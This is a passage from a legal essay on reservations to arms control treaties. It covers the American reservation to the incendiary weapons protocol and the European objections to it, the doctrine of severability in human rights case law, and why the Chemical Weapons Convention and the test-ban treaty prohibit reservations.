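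That phrase suggests that Kazakhstan knew it was departing from the text, since a state merely explaining a word does not need to set another article aside. The statement narrows the word for one party, so it looks like a reservation under the Guide's definition. But Article 13(2) only encourages parties to report measures that have worked against diversion, and the duties to prevent diversion are in Article 11, which the declaration does not affect. Although preventing diversion is part of the treaty's stated object, narrowing an invitation to share information hardly impairs the reason for the treaty, so the statement passes the test whether or not it is a reservation. Applying the same reading to Article 11 would have been much harder to defend, because Kazakhstan could then have claimed that an arms transfer lawful under its own rules was never diversion, even if the weapons reached someone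 the exporter had not approved. The record shows no objection to the actual declaration.

Other parties used declarations to commit themselves to stricter obligations. Liechtenstein and Switzerland declared that an "overriding risk", which requires a state to refuse an export, exists whenever harm is more likely than not after precautions. New Zealand reads the phrase as a substantial risk. These declarations do not need to pass the object-and-purpose test, because they take nothing away from other parties.

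The permissive clause has not led to many reservations, but this is weak evidence that such clauses are safe. The treaty leaves export decisions to national authorities, which reduces the need for exemptions. Some of the states with the strongest reasons to want exemptions are also not parties. The United States has signed but not ratified, and Russia and India have not signed.

### A ban without inspectors

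Imagine a treaty that bans a weapon and creates an inspectorate that may visit any site where it suspects a violation. The treaty does not mention reservations. State A accepts the ban in full but reserves the right to refuse inspectors on its territory.

Under guideline 3.1.5.7, a reservation to a monitoring provision is not in itself incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is that the provision is essential to the treaty's raison d'être. The second is that the very purpose of the treaty is to put the monitoring mechanism into effect, and the reservation excludes the state from that mechanism for an obligation it has already accepted. The second exception would apply to a state that had joined a ban and later joined a separate inspection protocol while exempting its own banned weapons from inspection. If a single treaty contains both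 the ban and the inspections, compatibility depends on whether inspection is essential to the treaty's raison d'être.

If state A joins a weapons ban but reserves against inspection, it has a reasonable argument that its reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A still has a duty not to possess the weapon, and inspection only checks compliance. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2006, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Rwanda. It upheld Rwanda's reservation excluding Article IX of the Genocide Convention because the reservation concerned the Court's jurisdiction and left Rwanda's substantive obligations unchanged. Governments have also agreed to weapons bans without inspectors, including the Biological Weapons Convention, so a ban can evidently have a purpose without them. Other parties can still use satellites, intelligence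 and trade records to monitor A. If they insist on inspection, A may stay out of the treaty and remain free to build the weapon.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that a court rules on a violation after another state has alleged one, whereas inspectors may be the only people able to discover it. A party that destroys its own stocks relies on evidence that A has done the same. If A can hide a stockpile without much risk, the other parties are exposed in a way that no party to the Genocide Convention is when Rwanda avoids a lawsuit. The UN Human Rights Committee has taken a similar view of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, describing "efficacious supervisory machinery" as part of its object and purpose, though the International Law Commission did not treat every part of that machinery as closed to reservations. In an earlier Commission debate, one member objected to a draft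 under which the monitoring clause had to be the treaty's raison d'être, because she thought it should be enough for the clause to be one of the essential provisions.

Reciprocity would not correct the imbalance, for the same reason as with the launcher cap. B would still owe access to C and D, so inspectors would come anyway. Without giving anything in return, A would learn from their reports that its rivals had disarmed.

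The better answer depends on how easily a state could cheat undetected. If the treaty bans large warships, which other states can count by satellite, inspection is useful but the ban works without it, and A's reservation is probably compatible. If it bans a nerve agent that an ordinary chemical plant could make, rivals need inspection to rely on the ban, and the reservation should fail. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty resembles the second case. It requires states without nuclear weapons to accept international safeguards on their nuclear material, which can be used in a reactor or a bomb. A state that excluded the article would be asking others to trust its word that it was not diverting the material to weapons, which is what the treaty is meant to ensure.

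A would probably ask for less, perhaps 72 hours' notice before inspections or the exclusion of two submarine bases. Whether such a reservation impairs the treaty depends on technical facts, such as how quickly A could move or destroy the evidence and whether the bases are large enough to hold a stockpile. Governments could disagree about those facts in good faith for years. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention avoided this argument by prohibiting reservations to its articles, including those on inspection.

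## The American reservation on incendiary weapons, the objections to it, and severability

In January 2009 the United States joined a protocol on napalm and other incendiary weapons, but reserved the right to use them in a situation where the protocol forbids it. Seventeen European governments objected, nearly all because they thought the reservation incompatible with the protocol's object and purpose. None treated the United States as outside the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties leaves open what a state has agreed to if its reservation is incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose. Under the doctrine of severability, the reservation is void and the state is bound by the whole treaty. Human rights courts developed this doctrine for cases they had power to decide. Arms control treaties seldom have such a court, and a state that dislikes the result can withdraw.

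### What Protocol III forbids

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, and a state that joins must accept at least two of them. Protocol III restricts but does not ban weapons designed mainly to set fire to things or burn people. Article 2(2) prohibits "in all circumstances" the use of air-delivered incendiary weapons against a military target inside a concentration of civilians. Article 2(3) allows attacks on such a target with incendiary weapons delivered by other means, such as artillery, only if the target is clearly separated from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions to contain the fire and limit civilian harm.

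When the United States signed the Convention in 1982, it said it might later make reservations for "humanitarian and military requirements". It ratified in 1995 but accepted only the protocols on undetectable fragments and on mines. The President sent Protocol III to the Senate in January 1997 (U.S. Senate, *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention*, 1997), and the United States consented to be bound by it on 21 January 2009.

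The American reservation to paragraphs 2 and 3 of Article 2 keeps the right to use incendiary weapons against military targets among civilians "where it is judged that such use would cause fewer casualties" or less collateral damage than other weapons. The United States promised to take all feasible precautions when doing so. For air-delivered weapons, the reservation replaces an absolute ban with a comparison of expected harm. For other incendiary weapons, it drops the requirement that the target be clearly separated from civilians but keeps the duty to take precautions.

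The reservation does not specify who makes the comparison. An understanding in the same instrument provides that commanders are to be judged only on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time.

The American government publicly justified the exception by explaining that only incendiary weapons can effectively destroy certain targets, such as biological weapons facilities, where high heat is needed to eliminate the toxins. But the reservation's text does not mention such facilities.

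### Seventeen objections

The objections all reached the depositary between 1 and 5 February 2010, probably because governments were working to the twelve-month deadline. Eleven of the seventeen objecting states were NATO allies of the United States. The table summarises their statements from the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. Austria, Cyprus, Poland and Sweden wrote that the "Convention" would apply, presumably meaning the Convention together with Protocol III.

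| Objecting state | Ground | Does the treaty still apply with the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Incompatible; leaves the rules to a commander's discretion | Yes |
| Belgium | Incompatible; could leave the Protocol without useful effect | Yes |
| France | Incompatible; cannot guarantee the protection of civilians | Yes |
| Greece | Incompatible; affects core provisions | Yes |
| Netherlands | Incompatible; 2(2) allows no exception, and 2(3) was a compromise | Yes |
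| Norway | Incompatible; limits the Protocol's scope unilaterally | Yes, in full, without the reservation |
| Sweden | Incompatible; contradicts the text of core provisions | Yes, in full, without the reservation |
| Switzerland | Incompatible; ignores the special nature of the two paragraphs | Yes |
| Austria | Incompatible; affects essential obligations | Yes, "in its entirety" |
| Denmark | Appears incompatible because of its broad wording | Not stated |
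| Ireland | Invalid because incompatible | Yes |
| Poland | Incompatible | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Incompatible on one reading, acceptable on another | Not stated |
| Cyprus | Incompatible | Yes, "in its entirety" |
| Finland | Appears to undermine the core purpose, protecting civilians | Yes; the reservation has no legal effect |
| Portugal | Incompatible; 2(2) allows no exception, and 2(3) is also a core provision | Yes |
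| Spain | Incompatible; contradicts the prohibitions | Yes |

The British statement shows most clearly that the governments disagreed about the Protocol's purpose. Britain objected if that purpose is to restrict incendiary weapons as such, but not if it is to protect civilians from the weapons' side effects and the reservation covers only biological weapons facilities and similar targets. If the purpose is to protect civilians, the American position is defensible, because a commander who spares a town by burning a store of toxins has served that purpose.

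Switzerland had the best reply to this. The general law of war already requires commanders to take precautions for civilians, and Switzerland argued that Article 2 replaces those duties with stricter, specific rules for one kind of weapon. A reservation that brings back the commander's judgement removes most of what the two paragraphs add. Denmark welcomed the narrower American explanation but did not withdraw its objection. The guidelines reproduced by the Centre for International Law support Denmark's caution, because under them the author's intention is determined primarily from the text of the reservation. If the United States had written the limit to biological weapons facilities into the text, the reservation would have been much easier to defend.

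The parties to the Convention have not objected to every reservation or declaration. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Singapore have all rejected all or part of Article 7(4), on wars of national liberation, and the United Nations record shows no objection to any of these reservations. Nor did anyone object when Britain and France accepted Article 2 of Protocol III while denying that air-delivered weapons are necessarily less accurate than others. The two countries disputed the reasoning behind the rule but did not claim a right to break it.

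### Three views of what the United States agreed to

The strictest view is that the United States is not a party to Protocol III. The International Court of Justice took the same position in 1951 on incompatible reservations to the Genocide Convention. Judge Hersch Lauterpacht argued for it more fully in separate opinions of 1957 and 1959, on French and American declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction. Simma and Hernández summarise the argument in *Legal Consequences of an Impermissible Reservation to a Human Rights Treaty*. They explain that an invalid condition invalidates the whole instrument, because the state consented on the basis of that condition. On this view the United States would also be free of the rules it accepted without reservation, such as the Protocol's ban on attacking civilians themselves with incendiary weapons, which is an outcome none of the seventeen governments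 wanted.

Another possibility is that the United States is a party to Protocol III except for the provisions it reserved. Belgium took this position in 1975 on the convention on diplomatic relations. It objected to reservations by Egypt, Morocco and others, but considered the convention in force between itself and those states, apart from the reserved provisions. On this view, paragraphs 2 and 3 of Article 2 of Protocol III would not apply between the United States and each objecting state, to the extent of the reservation.

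That is the outcome the United States asked for. In a UN report published in May 2010, Pellet called the approach "highly debatable" because it treats an impermissible reservation exactly like a permissible one. Sweden had similarly argued in 2005, on behalf of the Nordic countries, that Article 21(3) of the Vienna Convention, which sets aside the reserved provisions between the two states, was written for reservations that Article 19 allows.

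The third result follows from severability: the United States must comply with all of Protocol III in its relations with the objecting states. Sweden and Norway stated outright that the treaty applies in its entirety, "without the United States of America benefiting from its reservation". Austria and Cyprus also wrote that it would apply in its entirety, and Finland wrote that the reservation had no legal effect, so all three probably meant the same thing.

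Ten governments wrote only that their objection did not prevent the treaty from applying. This wording is consistent with both the Belgian position of 1975 and the Swedish one, so it does not settle whether the disputed rule binds the United States towards them.

### Belilos, Loizidou and the Human Rights Committee

Severability comes mainly from the European Court of Human Rights. In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), a municipal police board in Lausanne had fined Marlène Belilos for joining an unauthorised demonstration, and she complained that the board was not an independent tribunal. Switzerland relied on a declaration, made when it ratified the European Convention on Human Rights, that limited its obligations under the right to a fair trial. The Court classed the declaration as a reservation, found it invalid and applied the fair-trial article in full. It also held that it could assess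 the declaration even though the other parties had been silent about it.

The step was modest because Switzerland regarded itself as bound by the Convention whether or not its declaration was valid, and it had accepted that the Court could decide that question.

In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995), Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, complained that Turkish forces were keeping her from her land in northern Cyprus. Turkey had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for events on its own territory, and argued that if this limit was invalid, its whole acceptance was void. The Court struck out the limit and upheld the acceptance. Other governments had already protested against the limit, so in the Court's view Turkey had known it was doubtful and had taken the risk of losing it. The Court thus relied on what a state in Turkey's position ought to have expected, which is a much weaker kind of consent than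 in *Belilos*, where the judges could point to what the state actually wanted.

Simma and Hernández report that the parties to the European Convention came to accept this case law "somewhat grudgingly". They had reason to accept it, because the Court's judgments bound them and leaving the Convention would have put their place in the Council of Europe at risk.

The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, had gone further a few months before *Loizidou*. In General Comment 24, of November 1994, the Committee claimed the power to decide whether a reservation was compatible with the Covenant. It added that a state that made an unacceptable reservation would normally be bound by the Covenant "without benefit of the reservation". Unlike the European Court, the Committee cannot give binding judgments.

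Simma and Hernández defend this result for human rights treaties, where reciprocity has little force. If one state reserves the right to hold unfair trials, another state gains nothing from being released from its own duty to try its people fairly, so an ordinary objection puts no pressure on the reserving state.

The United States, Britain and France all rejected the Committee's view. The United States had ratified the Covenant in 1992 and reserved, among other things, the right to execute people for crimes committed before they were eighteen. At least eleven European governments objected. The United States replied to the Committee that its reservations were an integral part of its consent, so if one were ineffective, the whole ratification might be void. France likewise held that an incompatible reservation made the state's consent invalid, so the state was not a party. Britain replied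 that severance could only mean cutting out both the reservation and the part of the treaty it concerned, and that it was "hardly feasible" to hold a state to obligations it had expressly refused.

The British government had earlier done something very close to what it was now criticising. When it ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims, it objected to reservations by several eastern European states. It regarded those states as parties but their reservations as invalid, and said it would treat any application of the reservations as a breach. So severing objections to reservations in treaties on the conduct of war are older than *Belilos*, and a government's view of such objections may depend on whose reservation is at stake.

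### A presumption that the reserving state can rebut

The International Law Commission spent more than a decade looking for a position between these two camps. In 1997 it concluded that the Vienna rules were sufficient for human rights treaties too. Ten years later a working group of the United Nations human rights bodies proposed that a state with an invalid reservation should remain a party unless its contrary intention was "incontrovertibly established". Pellet thought this went a little too far, but by 2010 he had accepted a similar presumption.

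Under guideline 4.5.1 of the finished Guide to Practice, an invalid reservation is null and void. Under guideline 4.5.3, whether the reserving state is still bound by the treaty depends on its intention. It counts as a party without the benefit of the reservation unless it has shown that it would refuse to be bound on those terms. It may also declare "at any time" that it does not intend to be bound without the reservation. If a treaty monitoring body has found the reservation invalid, the state should make any such declaration within twelve months.

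This compromise makes severance the default but lets the reserving state's consent decide. *Belilos* is consistent with it, but *Loizidou* is not, because a state in Turkey's position could announce that it would not be bound without its condition. Under guideline 4.3.8 of the Guide, a state that makes a valid reservation never has to comply with the treaty without it. The outcome therefore depends on whether the reservation is valid, which the parties usually have to judge for themselves. Austria, one of the seventeen objectors, told the General Assembly's Legal Committee in 2010 that it welcomed the work on invalid reservations but wanted a more precise definition of them, according to a United Nations summary of the debate.

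It is doubtful whether guideline 4.5.3 would bind the United States to the whole of Protocol III. The American instrument of 2009 did not state that the country would refuse to join without its reservation, so the presumption that it is bound without the reservation applies at first sight. But the Senate made the reservation part of its consent, and the President could not lawfully ratify on other terms. The American reply to General Comment 24 also treated reservations as inseparable from ratification. A tribunal might well find that these facts establish a contrary intention, and the United States could in any case settle the matter by stating its intention in a letter.

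### How far governments have taken up severance

The seventeen objections to the American reservation soon became evidence in the debate over severability. Simma and Hernández note that Pellet cited objections that were only months old as recent practice in favour of severability.

Most of the other evidence concerns human rights. McCall-Smith (2014), in *Severing Reservations*, found that a growing number of states were "slowly opting for severability" in their objections, mainly under the core United Nations human rights treaties. Sweden has done so most consistently. Since 2001 it has used the severability formula against reservations to the Covenant by Botswana, Turkey, Mauritania, the Maldives and Pakistan, and against many reservations to the convention on discrimination against women. McCall-Smith reports continuing disagreement about whether severance is a special rule for human rights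 treaties or a general rule still forming.

States have also treated reservations as severable under other treaties. New Zealand did so in the 1970s when it rejected Chinese reservations to the convention on diplomatic relations. In 1995 Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden declared Egyptian statements on the Basel Convention, which regulates trade in hazardous waste, null and void. That treaty prohibits reservations, so the objecting states did not have to argue about its object and purpose.

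According to Pellet, the opposite reaction, refusing treaty relations with the reserving state, has fallen out of use. Governments evidently prefer to keep the state in the treaty and deny it the exemption. It is less clear whether this practice makes law. The Dutch lawyer Jan Klabbers, whom Simma and Hernández cite, saw the Nordic objections as an attempt to influence how the law develops. Sending a severing objection takes a government almost no effort, and the reserving state need not reply. McCall-Smith asks whether governments mean to signal a legal view to the reserving state or only to improve their own reputations. Changes in the conduct of reserving states would be much stronger evidence of a legal rule than the number of objections.

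### Severance without a court

Arms control treaties lack most of the conditions that made severance work in Strasbourg. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as adopted in 1980, had no procedure for establishing the facts of an alleged violation. China, France and Italy complained about this when they signed, and France and Italy had supported a West German proposal for a committee of experts. If an American aircraft dropped incendiary bombs on a target in a city, Sweden could call it a breach and the United States could answer that it had never agreed to the rule. No court could settle the dispute without American consent.

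In the launcher treaty, suppose that state A's reservation of 20 extra launchers for coastal defence is impermissible. State C announces that it is severing the reservation, so that A owes it a limit of 100, but A keeps 120. C can only protest, because it must still keep to its own limit towards B and D. If C presses hard enough to make A choose, A may declare that it will not be bound without its reservation, and C would then lose even the limit of 120.

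This has happened in human rights law. In 1998 Trinidad and Tobago left the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and rejoined at once with a reservation against complaints from prisoners under sentence of death. In 1999 the Committee held the reservation invalid and agreed to consider a complaint from one such prisoner. Trinidad and Tobago withdrew again in 2000, after which nobody there could bring new complaints under the protocol. Such a withdrawal would do more damage to an arms control treaty, because rivals may respond by leaving too.

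A declaration under guideline 4.5.3 might also be faster than an ordinary withdrawal. A party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons must give a year's notice to withdraw, and stays bound for longer if it is at war when the year ends. The guideline has no notice period, so a state with an invalid reservation could claim a right to leave sooner than a state that had joined without a reservation. Drafters could prevent this by requiring such a state to use the treaty's withdrawal clause.

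The case for severance is stronger where a treaty restricts how armies fight than where it limits what they own. Other parties to Protocol III do not endanger themselves much by obeying Article 2 while the United States claims an exception, because the rule protects civilians and was never an exchange of military advantages. The duty also cannot be split into separate duties between pairs of states, since an army cannot follow one rule for Sweden and another for Poland in the same bombing raid. Simma and Hernández rely on the same features to support severance in human rights treaties. They also record that participants in a 2007 meeting of Commission members and human rights bodies thought disarmament treaties might have special features affecting reservations, though the quoted minutes do not specify them. A cap on launchers is also indivisible, but it is a bargain, and each party's security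 depends on how many launchers the others have, whatever they legally owe.

Even with no court to rule on it, a severing objection can do some good. It denies the reserving state the argument that everyone accepted its exemption, and it gives a later American government that wants to drop the reservation a settled position to return to. It may also discourage other states from copying the reservation. These are reasons to object promptly and clearly, as Sweden did, but they do not justify drafting a treaty on the assumption that severance will repair it later.

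The American reservation has not been clearly tested in combat. Much of the criticism of incendiary weapons since 2009 has concerned white phosphorus, which the United States used in Afghanistan in 2011, according to Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Government Positions on Protocol III on Incendiary Weapons* (2012). The British campaign group Article 36 argues in its statement *The CCW should review Protocol III to better protect civilians* that the Protocol's prohibition is too narrow to cover the white phosphorus munitions used in recent conflicts. If so, the United States would not have needed its reservation to use those munitions. In 2026, sixteen years after the objections, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on prohibitions or restrictions on the use of incendiary weapons* still listed the American reservation.

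## Why the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty prohibit reservations

Seventeen governments had to argue about the purpose of a protocol on incendiary weapons because its parent convention has no article on reservations. Two later treaties do: the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans nuclear explosions. Both prohibit reservations to their main obligations and allow reservations to their technical text only if they are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The clause works well in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose drafters defined the weapon in detail and gave every party the same limited ways of easing its burden. The drafters of the test-ban treaty left "nuclear explosion" undefined, and governments have argued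 about its meaning ever since.

### Two tiers of text

The clause, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XXII*, begins "The Articles of this Convention shall not be subject to reservations." Its second sentence bars only those reservations to the Annexes that are "incompatible with its object and purpose". Article XV of the test-ban treaty also combines a full ban with a partial one, but divides the documents between them differently.

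| | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XXII | Test-ban treaty, Article XV |
|---|---|---|
| No reservations at all | The 24 articles | The 17 articles; Annex 1 (states by region, for electing the Executive Council); Annex 2 (the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty enters into force) |
| Only compatible reservations | Annex on Chemicals; Verification Annex; Confidentiality Annex | The Protocol, on monitoring stations, on-site inspections and confidence-building measures; the Protocol's own two annexes, on stations and data screening |

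The two annexes to the test-ban treaty are lists of states, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* shows. The technical detail is in the Protocol, so the word "annex" is a poor guide to where to find it. If a government could remove itself from the second list by a reservation, it would change the date on which everyone else became bound.

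The Annexes to the Chemical Weapons Convention bind the parties as the Articles do, because Article XVII makes them an integral part of the treaty with the same legal status. Some of their provisions are minor. In the August 1992 draft from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated both treaties, the Verification Annex exempts inspectors' aircraft from landing fees, and a state that insisted on charging them would hardly damage the treaty. A reservation removing a nerve agent from the list of chemicals subject to the strictest controls would do more damage. The agent would remain a banned weapon, because Article II defines chemical weapons independently of the lists, but other parties would lose the routine declarations and inspections that help them detect its production.

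The two tiers also settle much of the earlier case of state A, which accepted a weapons ban but wanted to limit inspections. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place on another party's territory where it suspects a violation. A could not use a reservation to refuse inspectors or exclude two submarine bases, because the convention bars reservations to Article IX. The rules on notice are in Part X of the Verification Annex, so a reservation demanding 72 hours' notice would be allowed only if it were compatible with the convention's object and purpose.

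The drafters were stricter about amendments to the Annexes than about reservations to them. They created a simplified procedure for technical changes but excluded Part X from it, because they thought the rules for challenge inspections too important. Yet they allowed reservations to Part X that are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A reservation that gave a state weeks to clear a site should fail that test, but one that allowed a shorter delay could start the kind of argument that the reservations clause was meant to prevent.

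### How the negotiators reached the compromise

Delegates negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention had not agreed on how to handle reservations by the end of 1989, according to Bernauer (1990) in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*. Some preferred to leave the subject out of the text, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and rely on the general law. Others wanted to prohibit reservations outright, or to allow them to certain provisions if they were compatible with the treaty. Sweden argued that states should not be allowed to make reservations about the treaty's scope, and that the text should explicitly ban any reservation about the use of chemical weapons.

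According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, Article XXII was a compromise between countries that wanted no reservations and the United States, which wanted to preserve the right of its President and Senate to make them. The negotiators separated basic obligations from implementing measures. Most countries thought that the basic obligations should not be subject to reservations, but that reservations to the implementing measures were acceptable if they were compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, because those measures "might not be necessary or practical" for every state. The article's wording was final by August 1992.

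Bernauer also records a warning that interpretive statements might amount to reservations. The final article does not mention such statements, so a party that suspects one is a disguised reservation has to rely on the general law.

The American government said the test-ban treaty prohibits reservations to restrain states that might try to undermine it and to give the others certainty. This explanation, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, also covers the Senate, which had claimed a right to make reservations to the Chemical Weapons Convention despite Article XXII. The Senate could attach other conditions to the test-ban treaty, but a reservation would prevent the United States from ratifying it.

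### The bargain that reservations could undo

In June 1992 the German diplomat Adolf Ritter von Wagner, who chaired the chemical weapons negotiations, circulated a defence of his draft. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note* (1992) described the main provisions as one compromise whose "real significance flows from their entirety". Von Wagner was defending the whole draft, not the reservations clause in particular, but his account of the compromises between states shows what a reservation could have upset.

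States with large chemical industries accepted most of the burden of routine inspection, and negotiators took their position into account when distributing seats on the Executive Council. Developing countries wanted fewer restrictions on trade in chemicals, and the draft linked industrial inspection to greater cooperation and exchange. The Council's powers also affected how much governments were willing to concede on challenge inspections. If a state could join with a reservation against industrial inspection, it could still vote in the Council on inspections elsewhere and ask for freer trade, while the states that had conceded those advantages in exchange for inspection would get no inspection of its industry in return.

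Equal treatment mattered most to states that had no chemical weapons. France and the United States wanted to keep their right under the Geneva Protocol to retaliate with gas, at least while they were destroying their stocks. Most delegations opposed this because only states with chemical weapons could use such a right. Bernauer reports that they considered the right discriminatory and contrary to the treaty's purpose. France had also proposed keeping a hidden stockpile during the destruction period.

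Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to use or possess chemical weapons, so a party may not retaliate in kind even against a state outside the treaty. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Thakur and Haru (2006) credit universality, equality and non-discrimination with encouraging states to join. They contrast the Convention with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows a few states to have nuclear weapons and prohibits the rest from having them. The Convention now has 193 parties, but that figure does not show how much equality contributed, because the prospect of trade restrictions on outsiders also gave governments a reason to join.

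A state cannot fulfill a duty to destroy weapons toward some treaty parties and not others. If it keeps 500 tons of nerve gas under a reservation that Canada has accepted and Iran has rejected, Iran must still plan for 500 tons. A ban on nuclear tests cannot be divided this way either, because the testing state learns how its warhead performs regardless of which parties accepted the exemption.

### When the general law requires unanimity

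Article 20(2) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties protects some small arms control treaties even if they have no reservations clause, because it lets a single objection keep a reserving state out. It applies only when the limited number of negotiating states and the treaty's object and purpose show that applying the whole treaty among all the parties was "an essential condition of the consent of each one".

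The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose fits Article 20(2) of the Vienna Convention, but it probably had too many negotiators for the rule to apply. The Vienna Convention gives no figure for a "limited number" of negotiating states. The Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty, had about forty members at the time, and another 28 states had observer status in 1989. The treaty was also meant for every state in the world. Applying Article 20(2) to it would bring back the old unanimity rule and give almost two hundred governments a veto over any reservation.

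Article 20(2) also depends on some government being willing to object, because Article 20(5) treats twelve months' silence as acceptance even where all parties must accept a reservation. An express prohibition is safer because a reservation that the treaty forbids is invalid even if no government objects.

Under Article XIV, the test-ban treaty enters into force only after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it. Article XV bars those states from exempting themselves from the ban when they ratify, so any of them that wants an exemption can keep the treaty from taking effect for everyone by not ratifying. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications from any states, so no single government could block it. Its negotiators had considered requiring every state with chemical weapons to ratify first, but agreeing on which states those were would have been hard.

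### Flexibility written into the text

A government that cannot make a reservation may still need a way to protect a military secret, miss a deadline or leave the treaty. The drafters provided for all three in the treaty text, where the same rules would apply to every party.

Withdrawal was the most contested issue. In 1989 some delegations wanted to forbid it, at least during the ten years set for destroying stocks, and others wanted to allow it at any time. Another proposal was a "pause" after four, five or eight years, when parties could review the treaty and leave. Under the final Article XVI, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 90 days' notice and explain the events to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The test-ban treaty has a similar clause with six months' notice.

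The state itself judges whether its supreme interests are at risk, so the clause does little to stop a determined government from withdrawing. But withdrawal has more drawbacks for the state than a reservation would. A state that leaves the Chemical Weapons Convention loses its vote and its right to request inspections, and it remains bound by the Geneva Protocol.

Protecting governments' secrets required a different solution, which was to give states time to prepare for challenge inspections. During the negotiations, some delegations wanted to allow only a few hours, others wanted 72 or 144, and someone suggested six months. Von Wagner's draft normally allowed up to 48 hours, or up to 120 if a state could not provide access sooner for reasons unrelated to chemical weapons. The Executive Council could stop an abusive or frivolous request, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

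Once inspectors arrive, the inspected state may protect sensitive equipment and information under "managed access" rules. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to parts of a site, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. Managed access protects much the same interest as a reservation for submarine bases would, while still letting inspectors in. The procedure has been little tested in practice because no party requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

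The ten-year deadline for destroying stocks nearly kept Russia out. On 12 February 1992 its foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, told the Conference that Russia could not guarantee to meet the deadline and would find it very difficult to ratify. Under the general law, Russia might have ratified with a reservation allowing itself 15 years. Von Wagner kept the ten years in Article IV and put an extension procedure in the Verification Annex. A state could start slowly and destroy more in later years. A state that still needed more time had to apply within nine years of the treaty taking effect, and the Conference of all the parties would decide and could impose conditions. Extensions could last up to five years, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996). A state with an extension also had to report every three months so that other parties could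 follow its progress.

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both after the last permitted date of April 2012. But both remained under inspection while they were late, and neither had a legal right to keep the weapons. A reservation with an open-ended timetable would have given them that right.

### A ban on explosions without a definition

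Article I of the test-ban treaty, in the text published by Justice Canada, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It does not define an explosion or state a minimum yield (the energy a test releases).

The omission matters because weapons laboratories carry out experiments close to the limit of what the treaty bans. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a hydronuclear test, such a reaction does start, but it may release less energy than the chemical explosives. Most governments hold that the ban covers hydronuclear tests but not subcritical experiments.

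Early in the negotiations, the nuclear powers wanted to permit some small tests. American officials proposed a limit equal to about four pounds of TNT, and Russian officials about ten tons. On 11 August 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty banning explosions of any yield, and the other nuclear powers later accepted this "zero-yield" standard. According to the American government's analysis of Article I, American negotiators thought that defining a nuclear explosion in the treaty was unnecessary and probably problematic. A useful definition would probably have required the nuclear powers to discuss in detail which weapons experiments they intended to continue.

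India wanted the test-ban treaty's preamble to declare that the treaty's principal objective was to end the qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons, and Pakistan made a similar proposal. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reports that negotiators accepted India's related wording only in the article on reviewing the treaty. India's sentence would have strengthened the case against very small tests, since their main use is in maintaining or improving warheads. The adopted preamble links a ban on all nuclear explosions to limiting qualitative improvement but does not make this the principal objective.

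Article XV cannot resolve a dispute over the meaning of "explosion". As with the launchers without guidance units, the answer depends on how clear the text is. Article XV forbids a declaration allowing tests with a one-kilogram yield if the treaty plainly covers every yield, but not if the wording is unclear. A state could also act on its own reading without announcing it, which would leave other parties with no statement to challenge.

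The negotiating history favours the zero-yield reading. In 2000, Russian officials told their parliament, which was considering the treaty, that hydronuclear tests releasing fission energy would contradict it. This is good evidence of what Russia accepted, though a sentence in Article I saying so would have been better.

### The Senate rejects the treaty

The United States signed the test-ban treaty in September 1996, and Clinton sent it to the Senate a year later. Opponents doubted that the country could keep its warheads reliable without testing and that it could detect small foreign tests. Some also argued that Russia did not accept the American reading of Article I.

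Because the test-ban treaty prohibited reservations, the administration offered six safeguards. The United States would maintain its warheads by scientific methods, keep its nuclear laboratories strong, remain ready to resume testing, improve its monitoring of other countries' tests, and collect better intelligence about their nuclear programmes. Under the sixth, if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify an essential type of warhead, the President would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and resume testing. This gave the Senate much of what a reservation allowing essential tests would have, but the United States would have had to withdraw publicly before testing.

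Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking their leaders to postpone the vote on the test-ban treaty, but the Senate did not agree on terms for a delay. On 13 October 1999 it voted 48 in favour and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds needed. Article XV, which prohibits reservations, probably did not decide the outcome. The opponents' main objection was to giving up tests permanently, and a reservation broad enough to satisfy them would have removed the core obligation for the United States. The other parties would have had little reason to accept such a ratification.

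### Russia's withdrawal and the American accusations

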